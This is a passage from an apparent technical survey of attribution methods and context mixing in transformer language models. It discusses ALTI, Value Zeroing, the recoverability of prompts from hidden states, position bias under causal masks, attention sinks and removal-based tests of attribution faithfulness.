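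where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Suppose three tokens contribute $(4, 0)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(0, -3)$, so the output is $(4, 0)$. Their lengths would give the tokens 40%, 30% and 30% of the credit. ALTI gives the first token all of it, because the other two cancel. This describes the output well but doesn't predict what happens when one of the other two is removed, which would change the output to $(4, 3)$ or $(4, -3)$.

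ALTI also multiplies its tables across all layers. To test it, Ferrando and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens in steps, up to half of the text, and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted class. A larger drop means the highest-scoring tokens mattered more to the prediction.

| Method (BERT) | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Singular or plural verb |
|---|---|---|---|
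| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Best gradient method | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.317 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Most of ALTI's advantage comes from taking direction into account. On short reviews, using the lengths from Kobayashi and colleagues gave a drop of only 0.134, while measuring closeness by Euclidean distance gave 0.300 and by the sum of absolute differences 0.317. ALTI's scores were also more consistent than gradient scores across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights.

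The results also show the limits of GlobEnc's test. GlobEnc agreed well with one gradient method, but removing the tokens it ranked highest had less effect than removing those ranked highest by the best gradient method. ALTI leaves out the MLP and the classifier on top of the model, so it can't give different explanations for different classes.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) includes the MLP by rerunning the layer. Its method, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero in all heads while keeping the attention weights unchanged. The score is the cosine distance between the original and new outputs at another position.

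The first test used sentences in which one word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha [blank] not disgust Anne", BERT has to choose "do" because of "pictures". In every layer, Value Zeroing gave such words more weight than other layer-by-layer methods based on attention did. In layers where it gave them more weight, a simple classifier also tended to be better at telling singular from plural from the layer's representations, with a rank correlation of about 0.65. In the last test, the researchers combined the scores over all layers and compared them with the effect of blanking out each word. Value Zeroing matched that effect best, but only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 after further training on the task. ALTI reached 0.17 and 0.19.

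*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* also objects that the mixing ratio treats the residual connection as preserving a token, although the representation it carries has already been mixed by earlier layers. The objection is right if one reads 80% of the previous layer's representation as 80% of the original word. Value Zeroing can't show how much of a position's own token survives either, because it leaves the residual connection untouched, though it can compare other tokens' contributions.

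The main tests of all three methods used BERT and related models. The closest equivalent for models that generate text is the 2026 work of Herasimchyk and colleagues. In that work, using measured residual weights brought rollout much closer to gradient measurements in ten language models.

### A small share can still identify a token

Brunner and colleagues measured both influence and recoverability in BERT, using 408 sentence pairs that averaged 58 tokens. For every position and layer, they calculated the share of influence that came from the token originally at that position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. An even split would give each token about 1.7%. In the first three layers, a position's own token always had the largest share, but in the last two layers, another token had a larger share in 30% of cases.

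The 30.6% after a single layer is far below the roughly 80% that stays in place according to the mixing ratio, perhaps partly because the two studies add up the other tokens differently. Suppose that in one layer a position's own part has length 1 and each of the 57 others has length 0.04, all at right angles to one another. Kobayashi and colleagues add the other vectors first and then measure the length of the sum, which is 0.30, so the mixing ratio is 23%. For the same layer, Brunner and colleagues measure each token separately and add up the sizes, which gives 2.28, so the position's own share is 30%. The studies also differ because the Jacobian includes the MLP and the effect of the inputs on the attention weights.

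To test whether the input can be recovered, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map for each layer to estimate a position's original embedding from its current representation. They then picked the token in the same text whose embedding was most similar to the estimate. After the twelfth layer, this identified the right token 93% of the time in texts they had not used for training.

A token can contribute only a small share of a representation and still be easy to identify if its contribution lies in directions that the context doesn't use. Suppose one word produces the representation $(9, 1)$ and another produces $(9, -1)$, where the 9 comes from the context. The context makes up nine tenths of the total absolute value, but the second entry alone is enough to distinguish the words.

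The 93% comes from a fairly easy task, because the map had to pick from about 58 tokens rather than the roughly 30,000 in BERT's vocabulary. The original embeddings also include a position vector, so the map could sometimes have identified the right token by its position instead of the word. Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3, so this is unlikely to explain the whole result. Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out that BERT's training also rewards keeping words identifiable, so the result may not carry over to models that generate text.

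The form in which BERT stores a token's identity also changes with depth. A map trained on the first layer identified fewer than 70% of tokens in the last two layers, but a map trained on the last layer worked well on most earlier layers.

Brunner and colleagues also proved that one can't always infer a head's attention weights from its output. In BERT, each head's value vectors have 64 entries. If a text has more than 65 tokens, one can move weight between tokens without changing the total weight or the head's output. For example, if value vectors had only one entry and three tokens had the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) would both give an output of 2.

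This weakens any explanation that rests only on the size of the weights for one text. But the two sets of weights imply different attributions. If the first value rises by 1, the output rises by 0.25 with one set and by 0.4 with the other. The model also computes one definite set of weights, which researchers can record.

As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, but it can remove too much. In the example, both sets of weights become (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which are the values 1, 2 and 3 divided by seven, so the third token ranks first only because its value is the largest.

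### Whether tokens lose their identity

Abdelhalim and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that tokens lose their identity, based on the falling cosine similarity between representations and the original embeddings. They did not train a map to recover the token from other directions, and they don't name the models they tested.

In BERT, Brunner and colleagues too identified fewer and fewer tokens after layer 4 when they compared representations directly with the original embeddings, but with a trained map they still identified 93% in the last layer. Abdelhalim and colleagues also argue that MLPs and normalization, which are both nonlinear, break any linear relation between layers. In BERT, enough of a linear relation remained for the trained map to work.

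*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) gives figures for GPT-2 Medium, which generates text but dates from 2019. It divides the residual stream into the token's embedding and a contextual part. The embedding's length stays at about 3.1 in every layer, while the contextual part's grows from 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23. The two point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.35, which the paper interprets as context overwriting the token's identity.

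For a token with these average values, the cosine similarity between the whole residual stream and the original embedding would be 0.15 in layer 1 and −0.03 in layer 23. By the test that Abdelhalim and colleagues used, the token would have vanished. Its embedding is still a term in the sum, about a third as long as the total, but the later additions cancel it in its own direction. These figures don't show whether other directions still identify the token. They are also not a mixing ratio, since the contextual part presumably includes what the MLPs computed from the token itself.

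A low cosine similarity is a good reason not to treat a deep representation as a copy of its word, but it isn't evidence that the word can't be recovered.

### Why different prompts almost never collide

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely lead to different final vectors. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers (the kind that generates text) with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.

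The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, because the model consists of sums, products, exponentials and similarly smooth operations. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, if a model had a single weight $w$ and gave the two prompts the vectors $2w$ and $w^2$, they would collide only at $w = 0$ and $w = 2$. A weight drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of equaling either value.

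One choice of weights that separates the two prompts is therefore enough. If the prompts differ in the last token, switching off attention and the MLPs leaves a final vector that is just that token's embedding plus its position vector. If the last tokens match, one can make a head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, all the collision sets together still have zero volume.

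Nikolaou and colleagues showed that training almost surely doesn't move the weights into one of these sets in any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Each step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't squeeze a region with volume into a set with zero volume.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the argument to every layer and listed common practices that it doesn't cover, such as clipping weights or gradients and training at low precision. The theorem also fails if two tokens have exactly the same embedding, though this has zero probability with random starting weights.

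The theorem guarantees only that the distance isn't zero. A distance of $10^{-12}$ would satisfy it, so the representations could still have almost completely collapsed. The theorem also assumes exact numbers. The final vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, and at 16 bits per entry it can take $2^{65{,}536}$ different values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exceeds this once prompts are longer than about 3,900 tokens, so some of them must produce the same vector.

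Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 passages of web text, Wikipedia articles and computer code and compared the final vectors of all five billion pairs. They found no collisions in any model. The smallest distance in the last layer was 0.62 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.27 in Mistral-7B, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. In a second test, they took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together and extended each one with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma 3 1B, this made about 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

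In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance rose from 0.001 in the first layer to 0.62 in the last. This rise may not mean that depth makes prompts easier to tell apart, because von Strauss attributes such growth to longer vectors. He found that distances relative to vector length stayed roughly the same across layers in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models. He saw no collisions at full precision, but some appeared when he rounded the activations to 4 bits.

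The two studies' findings on long prompts may be compatible, because the studies measure separation differently. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between prompts in GPT-2 rises with prompt length and then levels off. Von Strauss reports that separation gets weaker in longer contexts, but divides the distance by the number of tokens in which two prompts differ. Long prompts can differ in more tokens, so this ratio can fall even if the distance stays the same.

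### Getting the text back

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the representations at all positions in one layer. In a model that generates text, the first representation depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that representation. It keeps that token and repeats the search for the second position, and so on. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the number of attempts is at most $T$ times the vocabulary size, and gradients help to choose promising candidates first.

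SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. SIPIT also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from each of the compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

These results show that a token keeps its identity even in the last layer, in the sense that it can be recovered from the representation at its own position if the preceding text is known. However, SIPIT never has to recover a whole text from one vector. The theorem implies that the final vector alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient way of recovering the prompt from that vector to future work.

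*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* tried a different search on the last layer of GPT-2 Small. The search adjusts an artificial embedding until the model reproduces the target representation, and only then looks for the nearest real tokens. With up to 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidates per token, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%, so most of the failures in the smaller search came from its limits and not from missing information. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts on which the study compared the methods and was at least 27 times as fast.

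Many of the failures involved common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. According to the study, their embeddings lie close to those of many other tokens, so a tiny error leads to the wrong token. The pattern may also partly reflect how common these tokens are, because the study counts failures without dividing by how often each token occurs. How hard a token is to recover depends on its neighbours in the embedding table, which has little to do with how much the model relied on it.

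### Why recoverable information may go unused

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that their theorem provides a sound basis for studying models' internal workings, because when researchers fail to find some information, the reason can't be that it is absent. This answers the worry that mixing erases the input. But the theorem also holds for untrained models with random weights, and for every token in every prompt, so it can't be used to distinguish a token that decided the answer from one that made no difference.

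In the earlier example with three tokens, each 0 or 1, the whole input can be recovered from the number $0.7x_1 + 0.2x_2 + 0.1x_3$. Suppose the model answers "yes" if this number is above 0.5. The four inputs with $x_1 = 0$ give at most 0.3 and the others give at least 0.7, so the answer depends only on the first token. The other two tokens have no effect on the answer, even though they can be recovered from the number.

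An answer can depend on every input token and still not be enough to recover the input. Suppose each of three tokens is 0 or 1, and the answer is "yes" if an odd number of them are 1. Changing any one token always changes the answer, so all three matter equally, but each answer fits four of the eight possible inputs.

Measuring how much context a representation contains doesn't show whether later layers use that context. *LLM-Microscope* (2025), for example, scores each token by how accurately a model can reconstruct the preceding text from that token's representations. A high score shows that the context is available at that position. Testing whether later layers use it would require changing the representation and observing the effect on the output.

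Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, measured the directions in which the middle-layer representations of different prompts differ, and compared them with the directions in which a small change most affects the predicted probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two patterns of directions are identical, five models scored between 0.33 and 0.77. Two prompts can therefore be easy to tell apart partly because of differences that hardly affect the predicted next word. For the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the estimates of the sensitive directions are rough, because they come from only 200 samples and changed noticeably between the two halves of the data.

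A prediction can also react strongly to small changes in a direction, yet removing everything the representation holds there may hardly affect it, which is a warning for gradient methods. When Bell removed the 128 most sensitive directions from Mistral-7B's representation at the last position, the KL divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, was only 0.06. Keeping only those 128 directions ruined the predictions in the larger models, with divergences of 5 to 10, but this test is more severe because it removes almost 4,000 directions from Mistral-7B. In the GPT-2 models, removing the sensitive directions did more damage than keeping only them.

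## Causal language models: why influence gathers on early tokens

A model that generates text has to predict each token from the tokens before it. During training it makes these predictions at all positions at once, so a causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. The first position can therefore attend only to itself, while the last can attend to the whole text. Repeated mixing under this mask shifts influence towards the start of the text.

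### Why every layer favours the first token

Take three tokens, no residual connection, and attention that is uniform over the permitted positions:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer, the last position's weights on the three input tokens are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). At this point, the first position still holds only token 1, the second holds equal parts of tokens 1 and 2, and the third holds equal parts of all three. The second layer averages these positions, so the last position's weights become (11/18, 5/18, 2/18). After ten layers, the first token has 99.8% of the weight, and its share approaches 100% as more layers are added.

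As in any collapse, every position then has the same explanation. Here the explanation is also the same for every text, because it always traces the output to the first token. Many models put the same special marker at the start of every text, and such a model would give the same output for every prompt if it collapsed fully. Any model that answers different questions differently is therefore some way from full collapse.

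Long texts delay the collapse only a little. As with influence in graph networks, the weights describe a random walk. Here the walk starts at the last position, and in each layer it jumps to a random position at or before the current one. On average, it takes 8.5 layers to reach the first token from the thousandth and 15.4 from the millionth.

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the same limit holds when attention is uneven and changes from layer to layer, as long as the weights stay bounded and there are no residual connections or MLPs. The proof again relies on the minimum weight $\varepsilon$ that softmax gives every permitted token. The first position contains only token 1, and at each layer every other position takes at least $\varepsilon$ of its content from the first. After $t$ layers, therefore, at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$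 of any position's content comes from tokens other than token 1. As with the earlier bounds of this kind, $\varepsilon$ can be tiny, so we can conclude little about models of ordinary depth from the theorem alone.

They describe the mask as a directed graph in which the first token is the centre node, from which information can reach every other token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, a 2025 paper that treats such failures as problems of graph networks, likewise argues that the mask turns a fully connected graph into a directed one, which creates a position bias that a sequence of words does not have by itself.

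The attention mask determines which tokens the weight converges to. If the first $K$ tokens can all attend to each other, the weight converges to those $K$ tokens, and each keeps a share. If every token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, the weight still converges to the first token of the text, but this takes more layers. With 10,001 tokens and a window of 1,001, for example, the last token can't draw on the first until the tenth layer.

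Wu and colleagues connect these results to attention sinks, which other researchers have found on the first token under an ordinary causal mask and on all $K$ tokens under the modified one. This match with the theorem suggests a connection, but the theorem concerns the product of all layers, while a sink is a large weight within a single layer. In the uniform example, the first token ends up with all the influence, although no later position gives it more attention than any other token. The mask can therefore concentrate influence at the start without any sinks, and the sinks need a separate explanation.

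### What positional encodings change

Most models also favour nearby tokens. One method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. With a penalty of $m$ per token, Wu and colleagues estimate the weight that a position gives to the token $x$ places back, after $t+1$ layers, as proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-xm}$$

The first factor is the number of ways to cover the distance in $t+1$ steps, where a step may stay in place, and the second is the penalty. The weight peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$. For 32 layers and $m = 0.8$, the value in their experiments, the peak is 25 tokens back. Influence drifts towards the start by less than one token per layer, so it would take over 1,200 layers to cross a text of 1,000 tokens.

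ALiBi therefore leaves the limit unchanged, but approaching it can take far more layers than a model has. The estimate is exact only if all tokens have equal scores before the penalty and the start of the text is far away. Otherwise it is correct up to constant factors, which could move the peak. ALiBi models also use several penalties, and attention with a small penalty reaches much further back.

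RoPE, a more common method, rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with their positions, so that the score depends on the distance between them. If a model relies mainly on the slowest rotations, attention declines with the square of the product of the distance and the angle per token. This angle is about 1/10,000, so at a distance of 1,000 tokens the squared product is only 0.01 and attention hardly declines. Covering the same distance in shorter steps reduces the decline further, so that ten steps of 100 tokens together produce a tenth of the decline of a single step of 1,000.

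To test these predictions, Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find an item's label among eight labelled items. In the training sequences, the correct item was equally likely to be at any position. In the test, they placed identical items at two positions and compared accuracy when the correct label belonged to the earlier or the later one. Deeper networks favoured the earlier position more strongly with every kind of positional encoding. RoPE weakened this preference, and ALiBi's penalty weakened it much more.

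### What residual connections change

Herasimchyk and colleagues added residual connections to the theorem. In their model, layer $t$ keeps a share $1-\lambda_t$ of each position's content and takes a share $\lambda_t$ from attention, so standard rollout has $\lambda_t = 1/2$ and Wu and colleagues' theorem has $\lambda_t = 1$. Whether the weight collapses onto the first token depends on the total

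$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \lambda_t$$

If this sum is infinite, all the weight ends up on the first token. If it is finite, every token keeps a positive share at its own position, however many layers follow. A residual connection of constant strength therefore only delays the collapse. In the three-token example, the last position weighs the inputs as follows:

| Share from attention | After 10 layers | After 100 layers |
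|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connection) | 0.998, 0.002, 0.00002 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.30, 0.19, 0.50 | 0.989, 0.010, 0.001 |

*Weights on tokens 1, 2 and 3 with uniform causal attention, rounded.*

If the share from attention instead starts at 0.1 and halves in every layer, the shares add up to 0.2, and the third token keeps 87% of the weight at its own position no matter how many layers are added. In pre-norm networks with random weights, the share falls only as one over the square root of the depth, so the sum grows without limit.

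Real models have a finite number of layers, so the amount of mixing they do matters more than the limit. The third row of the table shows one intermediate case, in which the first and last tokens both have more weight than the middle one after ten layers. Influence has started to gather on the first token, while the residual connection still keeps half of it on the last.

Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that each of these forces acts in a fixed direction, provided that later positions attend on the whole to later tokens than earlier positions do. Adding a layer never reduces the total weight on the beginning of the text. A stronger residual connection or a positional encoding that favours recent tokens moves weight towards the end. With uniform attention and a fixed residual weight, only the last token has a high share at the end of the text. In their account, positional encodings spread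 this advantage to neighbouring tokens, which produces a broad U shape.

### The profile of trained models

To see whether trained models have this shape, they computed the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to each input embedding, averaged the gradients' sizes over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens, and scaled them to add up to one. The main comparison plots the profiles of Falcon 7B and Qwen3 8B. In both, influence was highest near the start and end of the text.

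They then tried to predict such profiles from the architecture. They measured the share from attention in each layer from the lengths of the residual stream before and after the attention step and the length of attention's own result:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert X_{\text{new}} \rVert + \lVert \text{Attn} \rVert - \lVert X_{\text{old}} \rVert}{2\,\lVert X_{\text{new}} \rVert}$$

For a stream of length 4 and an attention result of length 1 at right angles to it, this gives 0.14, far below rollout's 0.5. In the ALiBi models, they also set to zero all scores that depend on the words, leaving only the mask and the distance penalties. The prediction still came close to the measured profile, with an average distance of 3% of the text's length for Falcon 7B, 2% for the 30-billion-parameter MPT, and 11% to 15% for the other three.

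Rollout without residual connections misplaced the average position of influence by 62% of the text's length, averaged over all models and text collections. Since this method puts almost all the weight on the first token, the measured influence is centred roughly 62% of the way through the text. Influence in these models is therefore far from collapsing completely onto the start.

Because the calculation for ALiBi models ignores the words, it suggests that a good part of a token's average influence comes from its position alone. An attribution method can describe the model correctly and still give an early word a high score that almost any word in that position would have received. Comparing the score with the average for that position would help separate the word's influence from the position's. The evidence is about averages over many texts, so it doesn't show how much the words matter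 in any single text.

Language models also tend to find information near the beginning or end of a long text more reliably than information in the middle. The U-shaped profile may contribute to this, but Herasimchyk and colleagues didn't test whether it does. In the small networks that Wu and colleagues studied, accuracy was U-shaped only when the training data favoured both the first and last positions. What a model learns from its data could therefore matter as much as its architecture.

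### When different texts end in nearly the same vector

A model predicts the next token from the last position's final vector, which has a fixed size however long the text is. In graph networks, as *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) explains, squeezing a rapidly growing number of nodes into a vector of fixed size causes over-squashing. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, applied this idea to causal language models. They derived an upper limit on how much the final vector $y_n$ can respond to input token $i$:

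$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert \le C \sum_{\text{paths } i \to n} \;\prod_{\text{steps}} \left( \frac{\alpha}{\beta} + \delta \right)$$

A path from position $i$ to position $n$ takes one step per layer and never moves backwards. For each step, $\alpha$ is the attention weight and $\beta$ is a constant representing normalization. The term $\delta$ accounts for the residual connection and is 1 if the step stays at the same position and 0 otherwise. With five tokens and three layers, the number of paths to the last position is 1 from the fifth token, 3 from the fourth, 6 from the third, 10 from the second and 15 from the first.

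Early tokens thus have more paths to the output. In a graph, over-squashing mostly affects distant nodes, but in a causal language model the most distant token has the most paths. The formula only gives an upper limit, so it can't prove that the first token has the most influence. Many paths with tiny attention weights may carry less influence than one path with large weights. The formula also treats the attention weights as fixed, although they depend on the input.

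The second result, proved by Barbero and colleagues, compares a text with a copy that repeats the last token once more. The final vectors of the two texts become arbitrarily close as the text gets longer, if the positional information fades with distance. They call this representational collapse, and it differs from rank collapse, which compares positions within one text. A residual connection doesn't prevent representational collapse, because both texts end in the same token and the connection passes on the same embedding.

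The reason is again that attention averages. Suppose a layer averages all tokens evenly, the last token has the value 1 and all others have the value 0. With 1,000 tokens the average is 0.001, and repeating the last token raises it to about 0.002. Adding these averages to a residual stream value of 1 gives 1.001 and 1.002. Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose next number after 1 is about 1.008, so both results round to 1 and the difference is lost, though 32-bit arithmetic would preserve it. The proof that different prompts almost surely lead to different vectors assumes exact numbers, so it doesn't rule out this loss.

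In Gemma 7B, the final representations of a string of ones and of the same string with an extra 1 grew closer as the string got longer. At only about 50 digits, the difference between them was near the limit of numerical precision. Using random digits delayed this convergence, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart.

Barbero and colleagues also gave copying and counting tasks to Gemini 1.5, a leading model at the time. When they asked for the last digit of a long string of ones followed by a zero, the model began to answer "one" at a length of about 300. It did much better when the zero came first, which fits the path counts. In the counting tasks, errors grew quickly with length, and "100" was by far the most common answer, so the model was probably guessing from the rough size of the string.

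Adding a hint that the answer was not necessarily a one improved the copying results considerably, so information about the zero must still have been available to the model. The theorem also doesn't cover this task directly, because the two possible answers require different last digits, not a repeated one. Counting is closer to the theorem, but it is also hard for other reasons. The average of three identical tokens is the same as the average of five, so without a mask or positional encodings, attention has no access to the number of tokens.

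Representational collapse produces many attribution scores near zero. If removing a single "1" from an input containing 300 of them leaves the final vector unchanged, a score of zero for that token is correct, even though removing 200 of them might change the answer.

### Attention sinks as a brake on mixing

If too much mixing is harmful, training should favor ways of limiting it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention sinks limit mixing. Attention given to the first token is not available for mixing the others, and a sink with a short value vector adds almost nothing itself.

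One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker at the beginning of the text. The marker has the shortest value vector in the example and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head does almost nothing when the previous token is not an apostrophe.

To measure the effect on the whole model, they changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and tracked how the change spread through Gemma 7B. The change altered the representations at other positions much more when they left out the marker at the beginning of the text, and attention was also more even. This agrees with their theory, but a model trained only on text with the marker may simply work badly without it, which could also make changes spread more.

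Their training experiments avoid this problem. They trained models with about 120 million parameters on five billion tokens each and varied only the length of the texts. Models trained on 128-token texts formed almost no sinks. Sinks became more common as the length increased and then levelled off, while all the models reached a similar loss. Longer texts lead to more averaging, so the result supports the theory. It is also compatible with a simpler account in which a head more often has no useful contribution to make in a longer text, and its attention goes where it does little harm.

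Larger models have more sinks as well. The researchers counted heads in the Llama 3.1 family that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads with a sink | Other heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 32 | 46% | 17 |
| 70B | 80 | 64 | 73% | 17 |
| 405B | 126 | 128 | 78% | 28 |

The last column, calculated from the others, makes the comparison less clear. The larger models use at least as many heads per layer for mixing. They also have many more heads overall, and most of the additional ones attend mainly to the first token. This could protect deeper networks against mixing, as Barbero and colleagues believe, or it could mean that large models have more heads than they need for any one text.

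Another experiment shows that the sink depends more on the position than on the marker. The experiment compared models trained with markers only between documents and models trained with a marker fixed at the beginning, testing each kind with and without a marker at the start. Here a head counts as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention.

| Position of the marker in training | Marker at the start of the test text | Heads with a sink | Loss |
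|---|---|---|---|
| Between documents | Yes | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| Between documents | No | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Always first | Yes | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Always first | No | 0.05% | 7.56 |

In the first kind of model, whichever token comes first becomes the sink. The second kind relies on the marker, and without it the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 130. A method that scores tokens by removing them would therefore rank the marker far above every word, even though the marker is the same in every text.

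### Attribution to the beginning-of-text marker

The problem also appears with gradient methods. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automatically describes what groups of neurons do, where a neuron is one entry of the lengthened vector inside an MLP. The system uses gradient times input to trace a neuron's activation back to the tokens.

Arora and colleagues chose 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and examined the passages that activated them most strongly, taken from 1,000 web documents cut to 128 tokens each. In the later layers, most of the attribution went to the beginning-of-text marker. They suspect attention sinks are the cause. The general tendency of influence to gather on the first token under a causal mask could also contribute, and this measurement can't separate the two effects.

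They leave the marker out of all their token scores, and there is a good argument for doing so. The marker is always the same and can attend only to itself, so its representation in each layer is the same for every text and contains nothing about the words that follow. What it adds to a neuron resembles a built-in default, and someone who wants to know which words activated the neuron can reasonably ask what the words added to that default.

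But the size of the marker's contribution does depend on the text, because the text determines how much attention the marker receives. Suppose a head draws on two tokens, the marker with a value of 0.5 and a word with a value of 4. Normally it gives the marker 90% of its attention and the word 10%, for a total of 0.85. When a certain trigger word appears elsewhere in the text, the split becomes 20% to 80% and the total rises to 3.3, almost four times as much, even though the trigger's own value isn't part of the total.

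ADAG treats attention weights as fixed when it computes gradients, so it would give the trigger no credit through this head, with or without the marker. Excluding the marker removes a large, uninformative score, but it doesn't credit the words that directed attention towards or away from the marker. Finding those words requires either gradients that include the attention weights or changing the words and rerunning the model.

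Leaving out the marker also stops the scores from adding up to the neuron's activation. If the marker has 70% of the total and a word has 15%, rescaling the scores without the marker raises the word to 50%. That figure is fine for comparing words with each other, but it overstates the word's share of the activation. Reporting the marker's share separately makes the difference clear.

The scores without the marker were still useful in practice. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. ADAG found a group of neurons that it labelled "Dallas Texas", and switching them off reduced the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, so the group matters for the answer. The experiment doesn't show that leaving out the marker improved the groups or their labels, because it has no comparison with the marker included.

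Excluding the first token is harder to justify in a model without a fixed start marker, because the sink then falls on the first word of the prompt, which may matter to the answer. In "Dallas is in which state?", dropping the first token would remove the most important word, while keeping it would mix the effect of its meaning with its effect as a sink. One way to separate the two effects is to put a neutral token before the prompt, so that the sink can move there, and recompute the scores. In the models trained with markers only between documents, adding one at the start changed the loss by only 0.01.

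## Tests of attribution methods on deep models

If mixing undermines attribution, explanations should become less faithful the more a network mixes its tokens. Testing this requires varying the amount of mixing, computing attributions and comparing them with what the model does. Hardly any experiments do all three. Most compare several methods on one fixed model, which can still show how well each method handles the layers.

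### What removal tests measure

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), Jantsch, Koh and colleagues ran a typical test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They zeroed the embeddings of more and more of the highest-scoring tokens and measured how much of the correct next token's probability remained. They then kept only the highest-scoring tokens and zeroed the rest. The method's score is the average probability remaining in the second test minus the average in the first.

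| Method | Factual sentences | Questions about a paragraph | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention from the last position | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Average attention beat rollout on all three datasets, even though it does not trace anything through the layers. On factual sentences, rollout did worse than random scores. So multiplying the attention matrices together, which rollout does to account for mixing, made the scores worse.

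One weakness of the test is that part of the drop may come from how unusual the zeroed input is, as Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge. Another is that it can't show which words the model relied on when any of several would have been enough. In the film reviews, zeroing random words still left about 84% of the probability, presumably because many words expressed the same opinion.

Replacing a token with a similar one avoids the strange input but adds noise. Jin, Dong and Li (2026) did this in *RIFT* for 12 tokens per prompt in four language models with up to four billion parameters. When they repeated the test on the same tokens with different random replacements, the two rankings of the tokens by effect correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. An attribution method that correlates at 0.6 with the ranking from one set of replacements may therefore be about as good as this test can show.

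### Removing inputs to produce the explanation

Removing parts of the input and measuring the effect on the output can also generate attribution scores. Each run includes all the model's attention steps, MLPs and normalization, so this method doesn't require knowing what a deep representation contains. The measured effects are correct for the removals that were tried, however deep the model is, but each removal requires a separate run. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, measuring every token of a prompt containing a Wikipedia paragraph took 4.4 seconds for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 11.4 seconds for one with 3 billion.

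ContextCite reduces the number of runs by removing many parts of the text at once. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes how it divides the text into parts, usually sentences, then in each run removes a random selection and records the probability of the model's original answer. After at least 32 runs, it fits a linear formula that predicts the result from which parts were present. Each part's weight in the formula is its score.

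When parts of the input overlap in content, a linear formula can only approximate the model. Suppose two sentences both contain the answer, and the model succeeds if at least one is present. Removing either sentence alone changes nothing, so single removals give both a score of 0. A linear fit over all four combinations of keeping or removing the sentences gives each a score of 0.5. Neither set of scores shows that one sentence can replace the other. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, criticise ContextCite for its sensitivity to such redundancy and for the amount of computation it needs.

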